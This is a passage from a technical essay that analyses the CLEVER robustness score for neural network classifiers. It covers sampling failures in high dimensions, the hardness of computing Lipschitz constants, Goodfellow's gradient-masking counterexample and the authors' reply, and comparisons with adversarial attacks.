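$$(1-v)^n\approx e^{-nv}.$$

CLEVER's full setting of 500 batches gives $n=512{,}000$.

| Fraction of the ball | Chance that 512,000 points all miss it | Points needed to cut that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.3 million |
| 1 in a million | 0.60 | 3 million |
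| 1 in 10 million | 0.95 | 30 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.995 | 300 million |

The smaller setting of 50 batches moves each probability down a row, so sampling has a 60 per cent chance of missing a region that fills one part in 100,000. Increasing the sample to 30 million gradients would take about 41 hours for one image and one target class, at the speed that Weng and colleagues measured for ResNet-50.

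The formula also depends on $v$, which is unknown for the network under test. Without $v$, a sample can at best support a claim about most of the ball, but a certificate must hold for every point in it.

### Small volumes that are not small

In the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, a region with a ten-millionth of the ball's volume can contain nearly all the perturbations a user cares about. For example, a concentric ball with 98% of the radius has only about a ten-millionth of the volume.

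Uniform samples lie close to the surface of the ball because its volume is proportional to the $d$-th power of its radius. With $d=784$, a ball with half the radius has only $2^{-784}$ of the volume, or about $10^{-236}$. With $R=5$, the nearest of the 512,000 points in a run is typically 4.92 away from the image. A smaller $R$ moves the points closer to the image, but they still lie near the surface of the smaller ball.

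The same power law applies in every norm. Weng and colleagues report using $R=5$ in all their experiments, including those in the $\infty$-norm, where the ball is a cube with sides of length 10. Pixel values in those experiments span a range of length 1, so if the reported settings are taken literally, images with valid pixel values make up at most $10^{-784}$ of the cube.

Direction is as much of a problem for sampling as distance. The slice of the Euclidean ball more than one unit from the image along a given direction $u$, where $u^\top(x-x_0)>1$, extends four units to the surface. But it fills less than one hundred-millionth of the ball's volume, because the displacement from the image to a random point is nearly perpendicular to any direction chosen in advance.

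A network can therefore have a wide, simple steep region that sampling almost never touches. With $z=u^\top(x-x_0)$, let the margin be

$$g(x)=1.1-0.1\,z-100\max(0,\,z-1).$$

The gradient norm is 0.1 where $z<1$ and 100.1 where $z>1$. In more than 99 per cent of runs, all 512,000 sampled gradients have norm 0.1. The Lipschitz estimate is then 0.1, the quotient is 11, and the cap reduces the claimed radius to 5, but the prediction changes at a distance of 1.01. Checking the predictions at the sampled points doesn't reveal the error, because the margin is positive at all of them. The samples almost always miss the steep region because of the number of dimensions, even though it covers everything past $z=1$. On a line, as in the first section, the steep segment had to be thin for the samples to miss it.

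An attack that moves against the gradient would find this failure at once. The gradient at $x_0$ is $-0.1u$, so the attack would move along $u$ into the steep part.

Drawing the distance from the image uniformly between 0 and $R$, and then a random direction, would spread the points over all distances but would not change the distribution of directions. In 784 dimensions, the chance that a random direction comes within 60 degrees of a given one is below $10^{-49}$.

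### Gradient norms with finitely many values

The limit theorem requires larger batches than CLEVER uses. For ReLU networks it does not apply at any batch size, and an appendix to the paper that introduced CLEVER contains most of the reason.

Theorem D.1 of Weng and colleagues concerns a ReLU network with one hidden layer of $U$ units. Each unit switches on or off as the input crosses a hyperplane. The $U$ hyperplanes cut the $d$-dimensional input space into at most

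$$M=\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{U}{i}$$

regions. Within a region the same units are on, so the margin is linear and its gradient is constant. The gradient norm at a random point can therefore take at most $M$ different values. (The printed theorem calls the distribution function piecewise linear. Its proof derives a piecewise constant one, and the proof is right.) Two inputs and three units give $M=7$. With 784 inputs and 100 units, $M$ is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, although a small ball may meet far fewer regions than that.

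Froese and colleagues give a bound of order $m^{(\ell-1)d}$ on the number of linear regions of an $\ell$-layer network with at most $m$ units in each hidden layer. This bound is enormous but finite, so the gradient norm of a deep ReLU network also has a largest value, which it takes on a set of positive volume.

Call that largest value $L$, and let $p>0$ be the probability that a random point attains it. The distribution function $F$ of a single gradient norm then satisfies

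$$F(y)=1\ \text{ for } y\ge L,\qquad F(y)\le 1-p\ \text{ for } y<L .$$

The maximum of $n$ draws has distribution function $F(y)^n$. The limit theorem allows the maximum to be shifted and rescaled as $n$ grows, which means evaluating $F^n$ at a threshold $y_n$ that depends on $n$. The value $F(y_n)^n$ is 1 if $y_n\ge L$, and at most $(1-p)^n$, which tends to 0, if $y_n<L$. No choice of thresholds gives a limit strictly between 0 and 1, so any limiting distribution puts all its weight on a single value.

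The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem does not cover this case, because it applies only to non-degenerate limit distributions, meaning those spread over more than one value. Weng and colleagues include this condition when they state the theorem, but they then write that the maxima follow one of the three extreme value families without checking that the condition holds.

With batches of 1,024 samples, a smooth curve can follow the batch maxima closely when the steps of $F$ are many and small, and the good fits reported for CLEVER suggest that this often happens. But a good fit does not ensure that the curve's endpoint is close to the network's Lipschitz constant. If the largest value has probability 1/1,000, about 64 per cent of batches attain it. The sampled maximum is then exact, and extrapolating beyond it can only overestimate the constant, which is an error on the safe side. If the largest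 value has probability $10^{-7}$, the sample probably never contains it, and the fitted endpoint comes near it only if the unseen steps happen to continue the pattern of the seen ones.

This objection does not apply to networks with smooth activations. Weng and colleagues' two single-hidden-layer networks, for example, use softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, so their gradient norms vary continuously.

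### Estimating the endpoint

Even if the batch maxima followed a reverse Weibull distribution exactly, the distribution's endpoint $a$ would still be awkward to estimate, because it determines which observations are possible.

The textbook theory of maximum likelihood promises estimates that are approximately normal, with a standard error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. It assumes that the Fisher information is finite, which here is the average squared derivative of the log density with respect to $a$. That derivative contains the term $(k-1)/(a-y)$, which blows up as an observation $y$ approaches the endpoint. The density near the endpoint is proportional to $(a-y)^{k-1}$, so with $t=a-y$ the average includes

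$$\int_0 t^{-2}\,t^{\,k-1}\,dt=\int_0 t^{\,k-3}\,dt ,$$

and this is finite only for $k>2$, which explains the threshold that Smith and Weissman give.

Large shapes satisfy the regularity conditions and cause a different problem. Write the endpoint as $a=\mu+k\sigma$ and the scale as $b=k\sigma$. The distribution function becomes

$$G(y)=\exp\Big\{-\Big(1-\frac{z}{k}\Big)^{k}\Big\},\qquad z=\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

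As $k$ grows, $(1-z/k)^k$ approaches $e^{-z}$, so the curve approaches a Gumbel distribution centred near $\mu$, while the endpoint $\mu+k\sigma$ grows without bound. Nearly identical curves can therefore have very different endpoints.

As an invented example, let $\mu=8$ and $\sigma=0.02$. A shape of 20 puts the endpoint at 8.4, while a shape of 392, the value for a single smooth peak in the space of MNIST images, puts it at 15.84. For a margin of 1, the corresponding scores are 0.119 and 0.063, yet the two distribution functions never differ by more than 0.012. A calculation from the Fisher information suggests that, even with 500 maxima drawn from the second distribution, the likelihood would typically favour the true shape of 392 over 20 by a factor of only about three after the fit adjusts $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

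With 500 observations and a 5 per cent significance level, the standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects a curve only when it departs from the data by more than about 0.061, five times the gap between those two distributions. A steep region that one batch in 500 hits changes the observed distribution function by only 0.002. The fitted curve will therefore usually pass the test whether the endpoint is right, far too low or nonexistent.

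Weng and colleagues tested the curve on the same maxima they had used to fit it, which also makes the test more lenient than its nominal 5 per cent level. If the reverse Weibull were exactly right, far fewer than 5 per cent of images should fail.

Most of their networks meet that standard. The MNIST network with bounded ReLU units falls slightly short, with the lowest pass rate, 93.3 per cent, for the least likely target class and the 2-norm. A failure rate of 6.7 per cent on a lenient test is evidence that the model does not fit this network.

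### Fast methods that read the weights

Sampling gives too little information about the network to bound the maximum gradient norm, however long it runs. An algorithm that reads every weight could in principle bound it by checking each linear region, but complexity theory suggests that no such algorithm can do this quickly on every network.

Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. This does not rule out a fast approximation, but the theorem of Jordan and Dimakis mentioned in the first section limits how accurate one can be. It assumes the exponential time hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP and holds that no algorithm solves the satisfiability problem 3SAT in less than exponential time. Under this hypothesis, for any constant $c>0$, no deterministic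 polynomial-time algorithm approximates the Lipschitz constant in the 1-norm or the $\infty$-norm to within a factor of order $d^{\,1-c}$, where $d$ here is the encoding size of the network.

The proof encodes the problem of finding a graph's largest independent set as a network. An independent set is a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them, and finding even one close to the largest size is among the hardest approximation problems known. Jordan and Dimakis give the network one input per vertex and treat the inputs as labels of $+1$ or $-1$. For each vertex, they add a unit that switches on only near labellings where that vertex has $+1$ and all its neighbours have $-1$. Each unit that is on adds 1 to the gradient norm. The largest gradient norm therefore equals the size of the largest independent set, and a point where the norm is close to its maximum would identify an independent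 set close to the largest size.

So the hard part is finding the steep point, which CLEVER leaves to random sampling. The theorem's relevance to CLEVER is limited in three ways, though. It concerns the worst case, and trained networks may be easier than networks that encode graph problems. Its construction uses the whole input space, while CLEVER only needs to consider a ball. It also applies to deterministic algorithms, and CLEVER is randomized.

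Later work deals with some of this. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, study a much simpler family,

$$f(x)=\sum_{r=1}^{m}\max(0,\,a_r^\top x),$$

with one hidden layer, no biases and every output weight equal to 1. Such a function is convex, so minimizing it is easy. They show that deciding whether its Euclidean Lipschitz constant reaches a given threshold is nonetheless NP-complete, and that this remains true on the unit ball. The reason for the second part is simple: doubling the input doubles the output, so every slope that occurs anywhere also occurs close to the origin. On randomness, they note that their lower bound on approximation carries over to randomized algorithms if one makes the corresponding assumption about randomized computation.

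The problem can also be hard when the network has few inputs. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) shows that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Lipschitz constant of deep ReLU networks with a single number as input to within a factor below 22/21. The difficulty comes from depth. Two ReLU units can make a tent, a function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. Each further application of the tent doubles the number of linear pieces, so twenty layers divide the interval into about a million pieces. Relative to the interval being sampled, each piece is about as small as the one-in-a-million region in the table above.

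Froese and colleagues report that approximation within any constant factor is NP-hard for networks with two or more hidden layers. They also show that, if the exponential time hypothesis holds, essentially the best general method for the exact problem is to list the linear regions, which takes time that grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

### What extra knowledge would buy

The two-network argument fails as soon as something rules out the spike. The most natural candidate is a proved limit on how fast the gradient can change. Suppose that for some known $K$,

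$$\|\nabla g(x)-\nabla g(y)\|_q\le K\,\|x-y\|_p\quad\text{throughout the ball,}$$

and that the evaluated points cover the ball at resolution $\eta$, which means that every point of the ball lies within $\eta$ of one of them. Then

$$L\le\max_i\|\nabla g(x_i)\|_q+K\eta .$$

Some evaluated point lies within $\eta$ of the point where the gradient norm peaks, and the gradient can change by at most $K\eta$ between the two. The largest evaluated gradient norm plus $K\eta$ is therefore a sound upper bound on the maximum, obtained from finitely many gradients.

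Both conditions are hard to meet. A ReLU network has no finite $K$ unless its margin is linear on the ball, because its gradient jumps at every kink. A smooth network has a finite $K$, but $K$ is a bound on second derivatives and has to be proved. The second-order version of CLEVER instead estimates it from a sample, and a finite sample of second derivatives cannot bound their maximum either.

Then there is the cost of the covering. Each evaluated point accounts for a ball of radius $\eta$, so by volume alone the number of points must be at least

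$$\Big(\frac{R}{\eta}\Big)^{d}.$$

In two dimensions, about 16,000 points cover a disc of radius 1 at resolution 0.01, which is manageable. In 784 dimensions, covering a ball of radius $R$ at resolution $R/2$ takes at least $10^{236}$ points, and even a resolution of $0.9R$ takes more than $10^{35}$.

By the formula, a single gradient at $x_0$ covers the ball at resolution $R$ and gives the bound $\|\nabla g(x_0)\|_q+KR$. Even the best arrangement of CLEVER's 512,000 sample points has a resolution of at least $0.983R$ here, so using 512,000 gradients instead of one reduces the correction term by at most 1.7 per cent.

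If the domain is divided into cells, the number of samples needed to cover them still grows exponentially with the dimension. Nazarov and colleagues test several algorithms, one of which splits each input range into $k$ parts and samples every one of the $k^d$ cells. Splitting each range in two gives 128 cells for seven inputs and $2^{784}$ for 784 inputs. In their experiments, the number of cells showed no particular relation to accuracy.

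Knowledge of a network's structure can replace $K$. For the convex networks above, the gradient at $u$ is the sum of the weight vectors $a_r$ whose inner product with $u$ is positive. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana describe a guarantee that needs only a net, a finite set of directions with a member within $\rho$ of every unit vector. If $\rho^2\le 2\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, the largest gradient norm over the net is at least $L/(1+\varepsilon)$, so multiplying it by $1+\varepsilon$ gives a sound upper bound on $L$. This bound requires no limit on how fast the gradient changes, so it holds despite the networks' many kinks.

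The size of the net again grows exponentially with the number of inputs $d$, as $(1/\varepsilon)^{O(d)}$. An estimate within a factor of two requires a net with a member within 60 degrees of every direction, which takes more than $10^{49}$ gradients for 784 inputs. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that much of this computation is unavoidable if the exponential time hypothesis holds. Under that hypothesis, no deterministic algorithm for these networks can reduce the exponent on the combined input size and $1/\varepsilon$ in its running time below the order of $d/\log d$.

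## Gradient masking: the counterexample and the authors' reply

The spike in the last section has to avoid one particular set of sample points, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce it. In April 2018, a few months after CLEVER appeared, Goodfellow's *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* described a network for which almost any sample gives a misleading estimate. The network uses a kind of rounding step that people were already adding to real classifiers as a defence.

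The note is short and contains no experiments. It discusses gradient masking, any property of a model that makes its gradients uninformative without making the model robust. An attack that follows gradients fails on such a model, so it looks robust until someone attacks it another way.

### A staircase in front of a fragile network

Take an ordinary undefended network with margin $g$, and round every pixel before the network receives it:

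$$h(x)=\frac{\lceil cx\rceil}{c},\qquad \tilde g(x)=g(h(x)).$$

The function $h$ rounds each pixel up to the nearest multiple of $1/c$. With $c=255$, this leaves an ordinary 8-bit image unchanged, so every 8-bit adversarial image that fools the original network also fools the new one.

The function $h$ is constant between its jumps, so the gradient of $\tilde g$ is zero except where some pixel sits exactly on a jump. The set of such points has zero volume, so all 512,000 gradients in a CLEVER run are zero with probability one, and so are the 500 batch maxima. If the fitting routine returns anything, the fitted endpoint must be zero, which makes the quotient infinite and puts the score at its cap of $R=5$.

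Because $\tilde g$ jumps, it has no Lipschitz constant, and CLEVER is meant only for functions that have one. Goodfellow anticipates this objection and replaces each jump with a steep linear ramp that takes up a fraction $\delta$ of the step. The function is now Lipschitz continuous, and its gradient is zero except on the ramps. As $\delta$ shrinks, the chance that a finite sample contains a nonzero gradient goes to zero.

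### How narrow the ramps have to be

Goodfellow does not specify the size of $\delta$. The figure illustrating the ramps uses $\delta=1/5$, and its caption gives the chance of a zero derivative as $1-\delta$. That is correct for a single scalar input, but an image has many pixels, and one pixel on a ramp is usually enough to make the gradient nonzero.

Each of the $d$ pixels of a sampled point lies on a ramp with probability about $\delta$, so $n$ samples hit a ramp about $nd\delta$ times. For an MNIST image and CLEVER's full setting, $nd=512{,}000\times784\approx4.0\times10^8$. Masking therefore works only if $\delta$ is far below $2.5\times10^{-9}$.

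Wider ramps have the opposite effect. A ramp climbs $1/c$ over a width of $\delta/c$, so its slope is $1/\delta$, and a hit multiplies that pixel's partial derivative by $1/\delta$. Suppose $g$ is linear, with a margin of 1 at the image and a gradient of Euclidean norm 2 spread evenly over the 784 pixels. The minimum adversarial distortion of the original network is then 0.5. Rounding moves each pixel by less than $1/255$, so the minimum distortion of the masked network is between 0.39 and 0.61, whatever $\delta$ is. The exact Lipschitz constant of the masked margin is $2/\delta$.

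| Ramp width $\delta$ | Expected hits per run | Runs without a hit | CLEVER score | Radius certified by the exact constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.2$ | 80 million | none | below about 0.2 | 0.1 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 401 | practically none | below $1.5\times10^{-5}$ | $5\times10^{-7}$ |
| $2.5\times10^{-9}$ | 1 | 37% | 5, or below $4\times10^{-8}$ after a hit | $1.25\times10^{-9}$ |
| $10^{-10}$ | 0.04 | 96% | 5, or below $1.5\times10^{-9}$ after a hit | $5\times10^{-11}$ |

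When the ramps are as wide as those drawn in Goodfellow's figure, CLEVER underestimates the true distortion, which is the safe direction. With ramps of width $10^{-10}$, it nearly always returns 5, roughly ten times the true distortion. A sound upper bound on this function's Lipschitz constant would certify almost nothing, because the function is so steep on its ramps. At an intermediate width of $2.5\times10^{-9}$, two runs with different random seeds can give estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred million.

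### Rounding and saturated units

Ramps that narrow are a mathematical device and can disappear in single-precision arithmetic. Single-precision numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about $6\times10^{-8}$ apart, while a ramp with $\delta=10^{-10}$ is only $4\times10^{-13}$ wide. For bright pixels, the ramp therefore falls between neighbouring values and becomes a jump again, which puts the masked network back outside the class of functions CLEVER is meant for.

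Goodfellow answers that the theory behind CLEVER never strictly applies to a network run on a computer. The computer rounds outputs to a finite number of bits, so any function it evaluates is either constant or changes in jumps.

Taken literally, this argument would rule out every certificate derived in real arithmetic, even though in Murray's attacks on ordinary models, rounding broke certificates only at negligible radii. Rounding the outputs also doesn't change the gradients that CLEVER collects. For example, a program that computes $2x$ in single precision produces a staircase function with tiny steps, but backpropagation still returns 2 because it evaluates the formula for the derivative, which doesn't include the jumps.

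Rounding can cause gradient masking by turning a small derivative into zero. A sigmoid unit outputs $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and its derivative is $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$. In single precision, $\sigma(z)$ rounds to exactly 1 once $z$ passes about 17. The computed derivative is then exactly 0, so the unit contributes nothing to the gradient, even though its output would drop toward 0 if $z$ fell far enough.

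Goodfellow cites a case where this had already happened. Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, re-created a proposed defence that pushes hidden units into saturation. They attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by a fixed amount according to the sign of its gradient. Under this attack, a sigmoid network without the defence kept 2.5 per cent accuracy, and the saturated network kept 96.6 per cent. But for 97.9 per cent of the images the gradient was exactly zero, so the attack hadn't changed the image. Brendel and Bethge then computed the gradients on a copy of the network with slightly flatter sigmoids, and the resulting images reduced the original network's accuracy to 1.7 per cent.

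Neither they nor Goodfellow ran CLEVER on this network, and its units might be less saturated at a distance of five from the image. If the units stay saturated throughout the ball, however, the CLEVER score rises to its cap.

Goodfellow's last complaint is that CLEVER doesn't test whether the gradients are informative, so a user with a high score can't tell a robust model from a masked one. This is a little unfair for complete masking, since 500 batch maxima of exactly zero and a score equal to the cap are hard to overlook. Partial masking is harder to notice. If saturation removes nine tenths of the gradient norm at every sampled point, the maxima still vary and the fit looks normal, but the score is ten times too large.

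### An estimate of a bound

The note's abstract also contains a point unrelated to masking, that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." This point would apply to CLEVER even if every gradient were perfect, because the score would still come from a finite sample.

Goodfellow concludes that CLEVER has the same flaw as evaluation by attack. In one respect CLEVER is worse, because a successful attack gives a valid upper bound on the minimum distortion, while a CLEVER score can fall above or below that minimum and so is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Better gradients would make the estimate more accurate but would not make it a bound.

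### How common masking was in 2018

The counterexample matters more because people were building similar networks at the time. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, the conference that published CLEVER. All nine were presented as withstanding an attacker with full access to the network, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially, reducing the accuracy of four to zero.

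Athalye and colleagues group the causes into three types. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains a non-differentiable step or becomes numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time. Exploding and vanishing gradients come from very deep computations, such as a defence that runs a network on its own output many times.

These mechanisms can raise or lower a CLEVER score. CLEVER uses only the size of each gradient, so a gradient that points in a useless direction doesn't distort the score if its norm is right. Exploding gradients lower the score. Randomness tends to lower it too, because the norm of an average gradient is never larger than the average of the norms. Gradients that vanish or shatter to zero are the dangerous cases, because they make the score too high.

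Against shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues devised Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. The attack runs the network forward exactly as its owner deployed it. In the backward pass, which computes the gradient, it replaces the non-differentiable step with a smooth stand-in. Many defences clean or round the image and leave it nearly unchanged, so $h(x)\approx x$ and the identity function can serve as the stand-in:

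$$\nabla_x\,g(h(x))\;\approx\;\nabla g(\hat x)\Big|_{\hat x=h(x)} .$$

Using the stand-in for the forward pass as well made the attack far weaker against one defence and useless against another. Even when BPDA works, each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps. These errors don't invalidate a successful attack, because it ends by running the real network on the image it has found to check that the prediction has changed.

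### The reply of October 2018

Weng and colleagues answered Goodfellow in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, which also introduced the second-order score. They say BPDA safely eliminates the concern about masking, and add arguments about logits, random sampling and the purpose of CLEVER.

**Logits.** Many attacks follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the softmax probabilities $p_j$ that a network derives from its logits. For an image of class $c$ that gradient is

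$$\nabla\,\mathrm{CE}=\sum_{j\ne c}p_j\,\nabla(f_j-f_c).$$

When the network is very confident, every $p_j$ in the sum is tiny. The computer may round them all to zero, which makes the gradient zero too. CLEVER differentiates the margin $f_c-f_j$ directly, so its gradient has no $p_j$ factor.

Later work supports this part of the reply. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, identify underflow and rounding in the cross-entropy gradient as a reason attacks overestimate robustness, and reduce the error by rescaling the logits. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained undefended classifiers to decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. For one image, a network produced the logits 49.2 and −48.6, which became probabilities of exactly 1 and 0, and the gradient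 vanished.

One of their networks, a ResNet-20, correctly classified all 1,000 test images even after a cross-entropy attack that could change every pixel by any amount. The same attack made the network misclassify every image when the loss was based on the difference of the logits, which is CLEVER's margin up to sign.

But Goodfellow's example concerned sigmoid units inside the network. In the sigmoid network that Brendel and Bethge attacked, the zeros arise in the hidden layers, and the gradient of a logit has to pass through those layers too. Weng and colleagues claim that using logits frees CLEVER from "the saturation of the sigmoid units", but it only avoids saturation in the final softmax. (It would have helped with Brendel and Bethge's ReLU network, where the softmax was what saturated.)

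Some models have misleading gradients only close to the data. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that training a network on adversarial examples, called adversarial training, can make the loss curve sharply around data points, so one-step attacks fail. Weng and colleagues argue that CLEVER is likely to escape such regions because it computes gradients at many random points.

That is plausible, since nearly all of those points lie far from the image. But if the curvature near the image produces the steepest gradients in the ball, points outside that region will miss them. Random points also don't help against Goodfellow's staircase, which covers the entire input space.

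Weng and colleagues describe CLEVER as a white-box tool for designers, who know how their network processes an input and which defences it contains. They say Goodfellow's concern applies to the black-box setting, where an outsider has to estimate gradients from small changes in the output.

This answers the general argument about rounding, since backpropagation doesn't measure differences between rounded outputs, but it doesn't answer the staircase or the saturated units. Neither depends on the black-box setting. The staircase's gradient, for example, is zero even with full access to the code. The reply states that the score will be reasonable "unless backpropagation fails", and masking is a case where backpropagation gives no useful gradient.

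Weng and colleagues use BPDA to deal with the staircase. To score a network with an input transformation $h$, they draw $x$ from the ball as usual, compute $\hat x=h(x)$, and backpropagate through the network only as far as $\hat x$. They then use the norm of $\nabla g(\hat x)$ in the batch in place of the true gradient norm at $x$.

### The DenseNet experiment

They tested this on DenseNet-121, a 121-layer ImageNet classifier, with 100 randomly chosen validation images (skipping misclassified ones) and 200 batches of 1,024 points. One transformation kept the top three of the eight bits in each colour channel and set the rest to zero, which makes it a coarse version of Goodfellow's staircase. The other was JPEG compression at quality 75. The average scores in the 2-norm were:

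| Network | Runner-up target | Random target | Least likely target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transformation | 0.142 | 0.356 | 0.447 |
| Bit-depth reduction, with BPDA | 0.102 | 0.262 | 0.347 |
| JPEG compression, with BPDA | 0.115 | 0.278 | 0.363 |

The averages fell by between 19 and 28 per cent. Weng and colleagues put more weight on the averages not rising, and infer that the transformations add no intrinsic robustness. All the averages are below the distortions that an attack found on the same images, which averaged 0.206, 0.528 and 0.661 for the three targets.

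The experiment shows that BPDA supplies usable gradients, because with zero gradients the bit-depth scores would have reached the cap. But Weng and colleagues report no scores for the transformed networks without BPDA, so they don't measure the failure they set out to repair. They also don't explain the fall in scores, which could come from smaller margins or larger gradients at the transformed images.

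The finding of no added robustness follows partly from the method itself. Using the identity in place of the transformation in BPDA amounts to assuming that small changes to the image reach the network unaltered. The Lipschitz estimate therefore does not reflect any damping or amplification of those changes by the transformation.

### The score of a substitute

BPDA gives CLEVER the gradient of the undefended network $g$ at transformed images. The fitted endpoint is therefore an estimate for $g$, but the deployed classifier computes $g(h(x))$. When $h$ is a hard staircase, $g(h(x))$ has no finite Lipschitz constant on any ball where it jumps, so the theorem does not connect the resulting score to the deployed classifier's minimum distortion.

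The two functions can differ a good deal. Under the bit-depth reduction above, a pixel at level 96 (out of 255) passes through unchanged, but a pixel at level 95 becomes 64. Lowering a pixel from 96 to 95 therefore lowers the network's input by 32 levels.

Suppose that $g$ is linear, that all 150,528 entries of its gradient have the same size, and that the pixel levels are spread evenly from 0 to 255. Let the margin at the transformed image be 0.36 times the gradient norm, so that CLEVER with BPDA gives a score of 0.36. There is no sampling error, because $g$ is linear. About 4,100 pixel values now sit at an edge where a change of one level in the harmful direction moves the network's input by 32 levels. Changing 1,113 of them is enough to flip the prediction, and the Euclidean size of that perturbation is

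$$\frac{\sqrt{1113}}{255}\approx0.13 .$$

The transformed network fails at a perturbation little more than a third the size of its CLEVER score, and the substitution alone causes the error. Real images and gradients are less regular than those in this example, so the factor could be smaller or larger in practice.

BPDA is safer in an attack than in CLEVER because the attack checks its result on the deployed network. CLEVER uses the approximate gradients in the denominator of its score and never compares that score with the deployed network's behaviour.

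The reply therefore fixes CLEVER for a designer who knows which step masks the gradients and has a good smooth replacement for it. Goodfellow's note had already allowed for a similar case, in which a user who knows about the problem and can remove the staircase may get reasonable estimates. But BPDA can't find a masking step that nobody has noticed. The reply also doesn't address the remark about estimates and bounds, and still calls CLEVER an estimated lower bound. Its closing claim that its discussion and results "remedy the concerns" is therefore too strong.

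### Finding masking that nobody planned

Athalye and colleagues list warning signs of gradient masking, and note that these may not catch every case. Masking is likely if one-step attacks beat iterative ones, or if black-box attacks beat attacks that use the gradient. Another sign is that random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. An attack's success rate should also keep rising as the permitted perturbation grows, and reach 100 per cent once any perturbation is allowed. CLEVER was promoted as independent of attacks, but all of these tests require running them, so a user who applies the tests gives up some of that independence.

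A test that needs less computation checks whether the gradient matches measured changes in the loss. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence, takes ten random directions per image, computes the slope of the loss along each from the backpropagated gradient, and compares it with the measured change in the loss over steps of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. The mismatches were mostly between 0.001 and 0.01 in size, against a median gradient norm of 1.67, and the paper concludes that its defence doesn't mask gradients.

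CLEVER could run this check at some of its sampled points with a few extra forward passes per point. The check would detect the hard staircase, where backpropagation gives a slope of zero but the output changes once a step is long enough to cross some jumps. It would miss a steep region between the sampled points.

Gradient masking has continued to mislead evaluators. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, re-examined a defence that combines noisy copies of an image at several resolutions with predictions from several layers of the network. Under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, the defence kept 62 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48 per cent on CIFAR-100. Attacks on it also produced perturbations that looked like the target class, which many people took as a good sign.

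Existing tests would have revealed the problem. In one, the evaluator retrains the last layer to guarantee that every input has an adversarial example nearby, then runs the original attack. The attack found these planted examples only 60 per cent of the time.

Zhang and colleagues traced much of the masking to the rule that combines the layers' predictions. As in BPDA, they optimized their adversarial images against a substitute model, which used a plain average instead of that rule, and then tested the images on the real defence. With averaging over the defence's randomness and some further tuning, this attack cut accuracy to 11 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 14 per cent on CIFAR-100.

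Compression was one of the two transformations in the DenseNet experiment, and *Keep It Real* (2025) studies defences that compress an image before classifying it. Replacing the gradient of one learned compressor, Hyperprior, with random noise left the defence looking about as robust as before, so the paper attributes Hyperprior's apparent robustness to gradient masking.

There is no general detector for gradient masking yet. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey of research on adversarial robustness, lists it as a still-evolving problem and finds no single procedure that covers deterministic, randomized, multimodal and agentic systems alike.

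## What comparisons with attacks show

A successful attack can refute a CLEVER score, regardless of how the network's gradients behave. Let $r$ be the minimum adversarial distortion of an image, $s$ its CLEVER score and $d$ the size of an adversarial perturbation found by an attack. Since $r$ is the minimum, $r\le d$. If $s>d$, then $s>r$, so the score is not a valid lower bound on $r$. If $s\le d$, the score may or may not be a valid bound, and the attack result isn't enough to tell which.

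The comparison is a weak test if the attack is weak. Goodfellow points out that attacks aren't optimal and tend to overestimate the perturbation needed to change the model's prediction. A weak attack finds only large perturbations, so almost any score will be smaller than them and pass the test.

### Two attacks on eleven networks

Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER scores with attacks on eleven networks. For each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used a network with one hidden layer of softplus units, a seven-layer convolutional network, and two defended versions of the convolutional network, one with defensive distillation and one with bounded ReLU units. For ImageNet, they used Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and MobileNet.

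The stronger attack in the 2-norm came from Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). To make the network predict a target class $t$, it looks for the $\delta$ that minimizes

$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\,\max\Big\{\max_{i\ne t}f_i(x_0+\delta)-f_t(x_0+\delta),\;0\Big\}.$$

The first term keeps the perturbation small, and the second becomes zero once class $t$ has the highest score. The constant $c$ balances the two, and the attack tries several values of $c$. Carlini and Wagner found perturbations two to ten times smaller in the 2-norm than the best earlier attacks did.

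The other attack, the iterative fast gradient sign method, repeats the sign step with a smaller step size. Each step changes every pixel, which suits the $\infty$-norm because that norm measures only the largest change to any pixel. Fifty steps were enough for most networks, but the distilled ones needed 250 on CIFAR-10 and 500 on MNIST before the attack succeeded on every image. Stopping at fifty would have made distillation seem to provide more robustness than it did.

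Weng and colleagues skipped misclassified images and computed the scores for the same images and target classes that the attacks used. Each cell below gives the average CLEVER score, then the average Carlini–Wagner distortion, both in the 2-norm. Bold marks the cells where the score is larger.

| Network | Runner-up target | Random target | Least likely target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | **1.383 / 1.128** | 1.432 / 1.833 | 1.409 / 2.575 |
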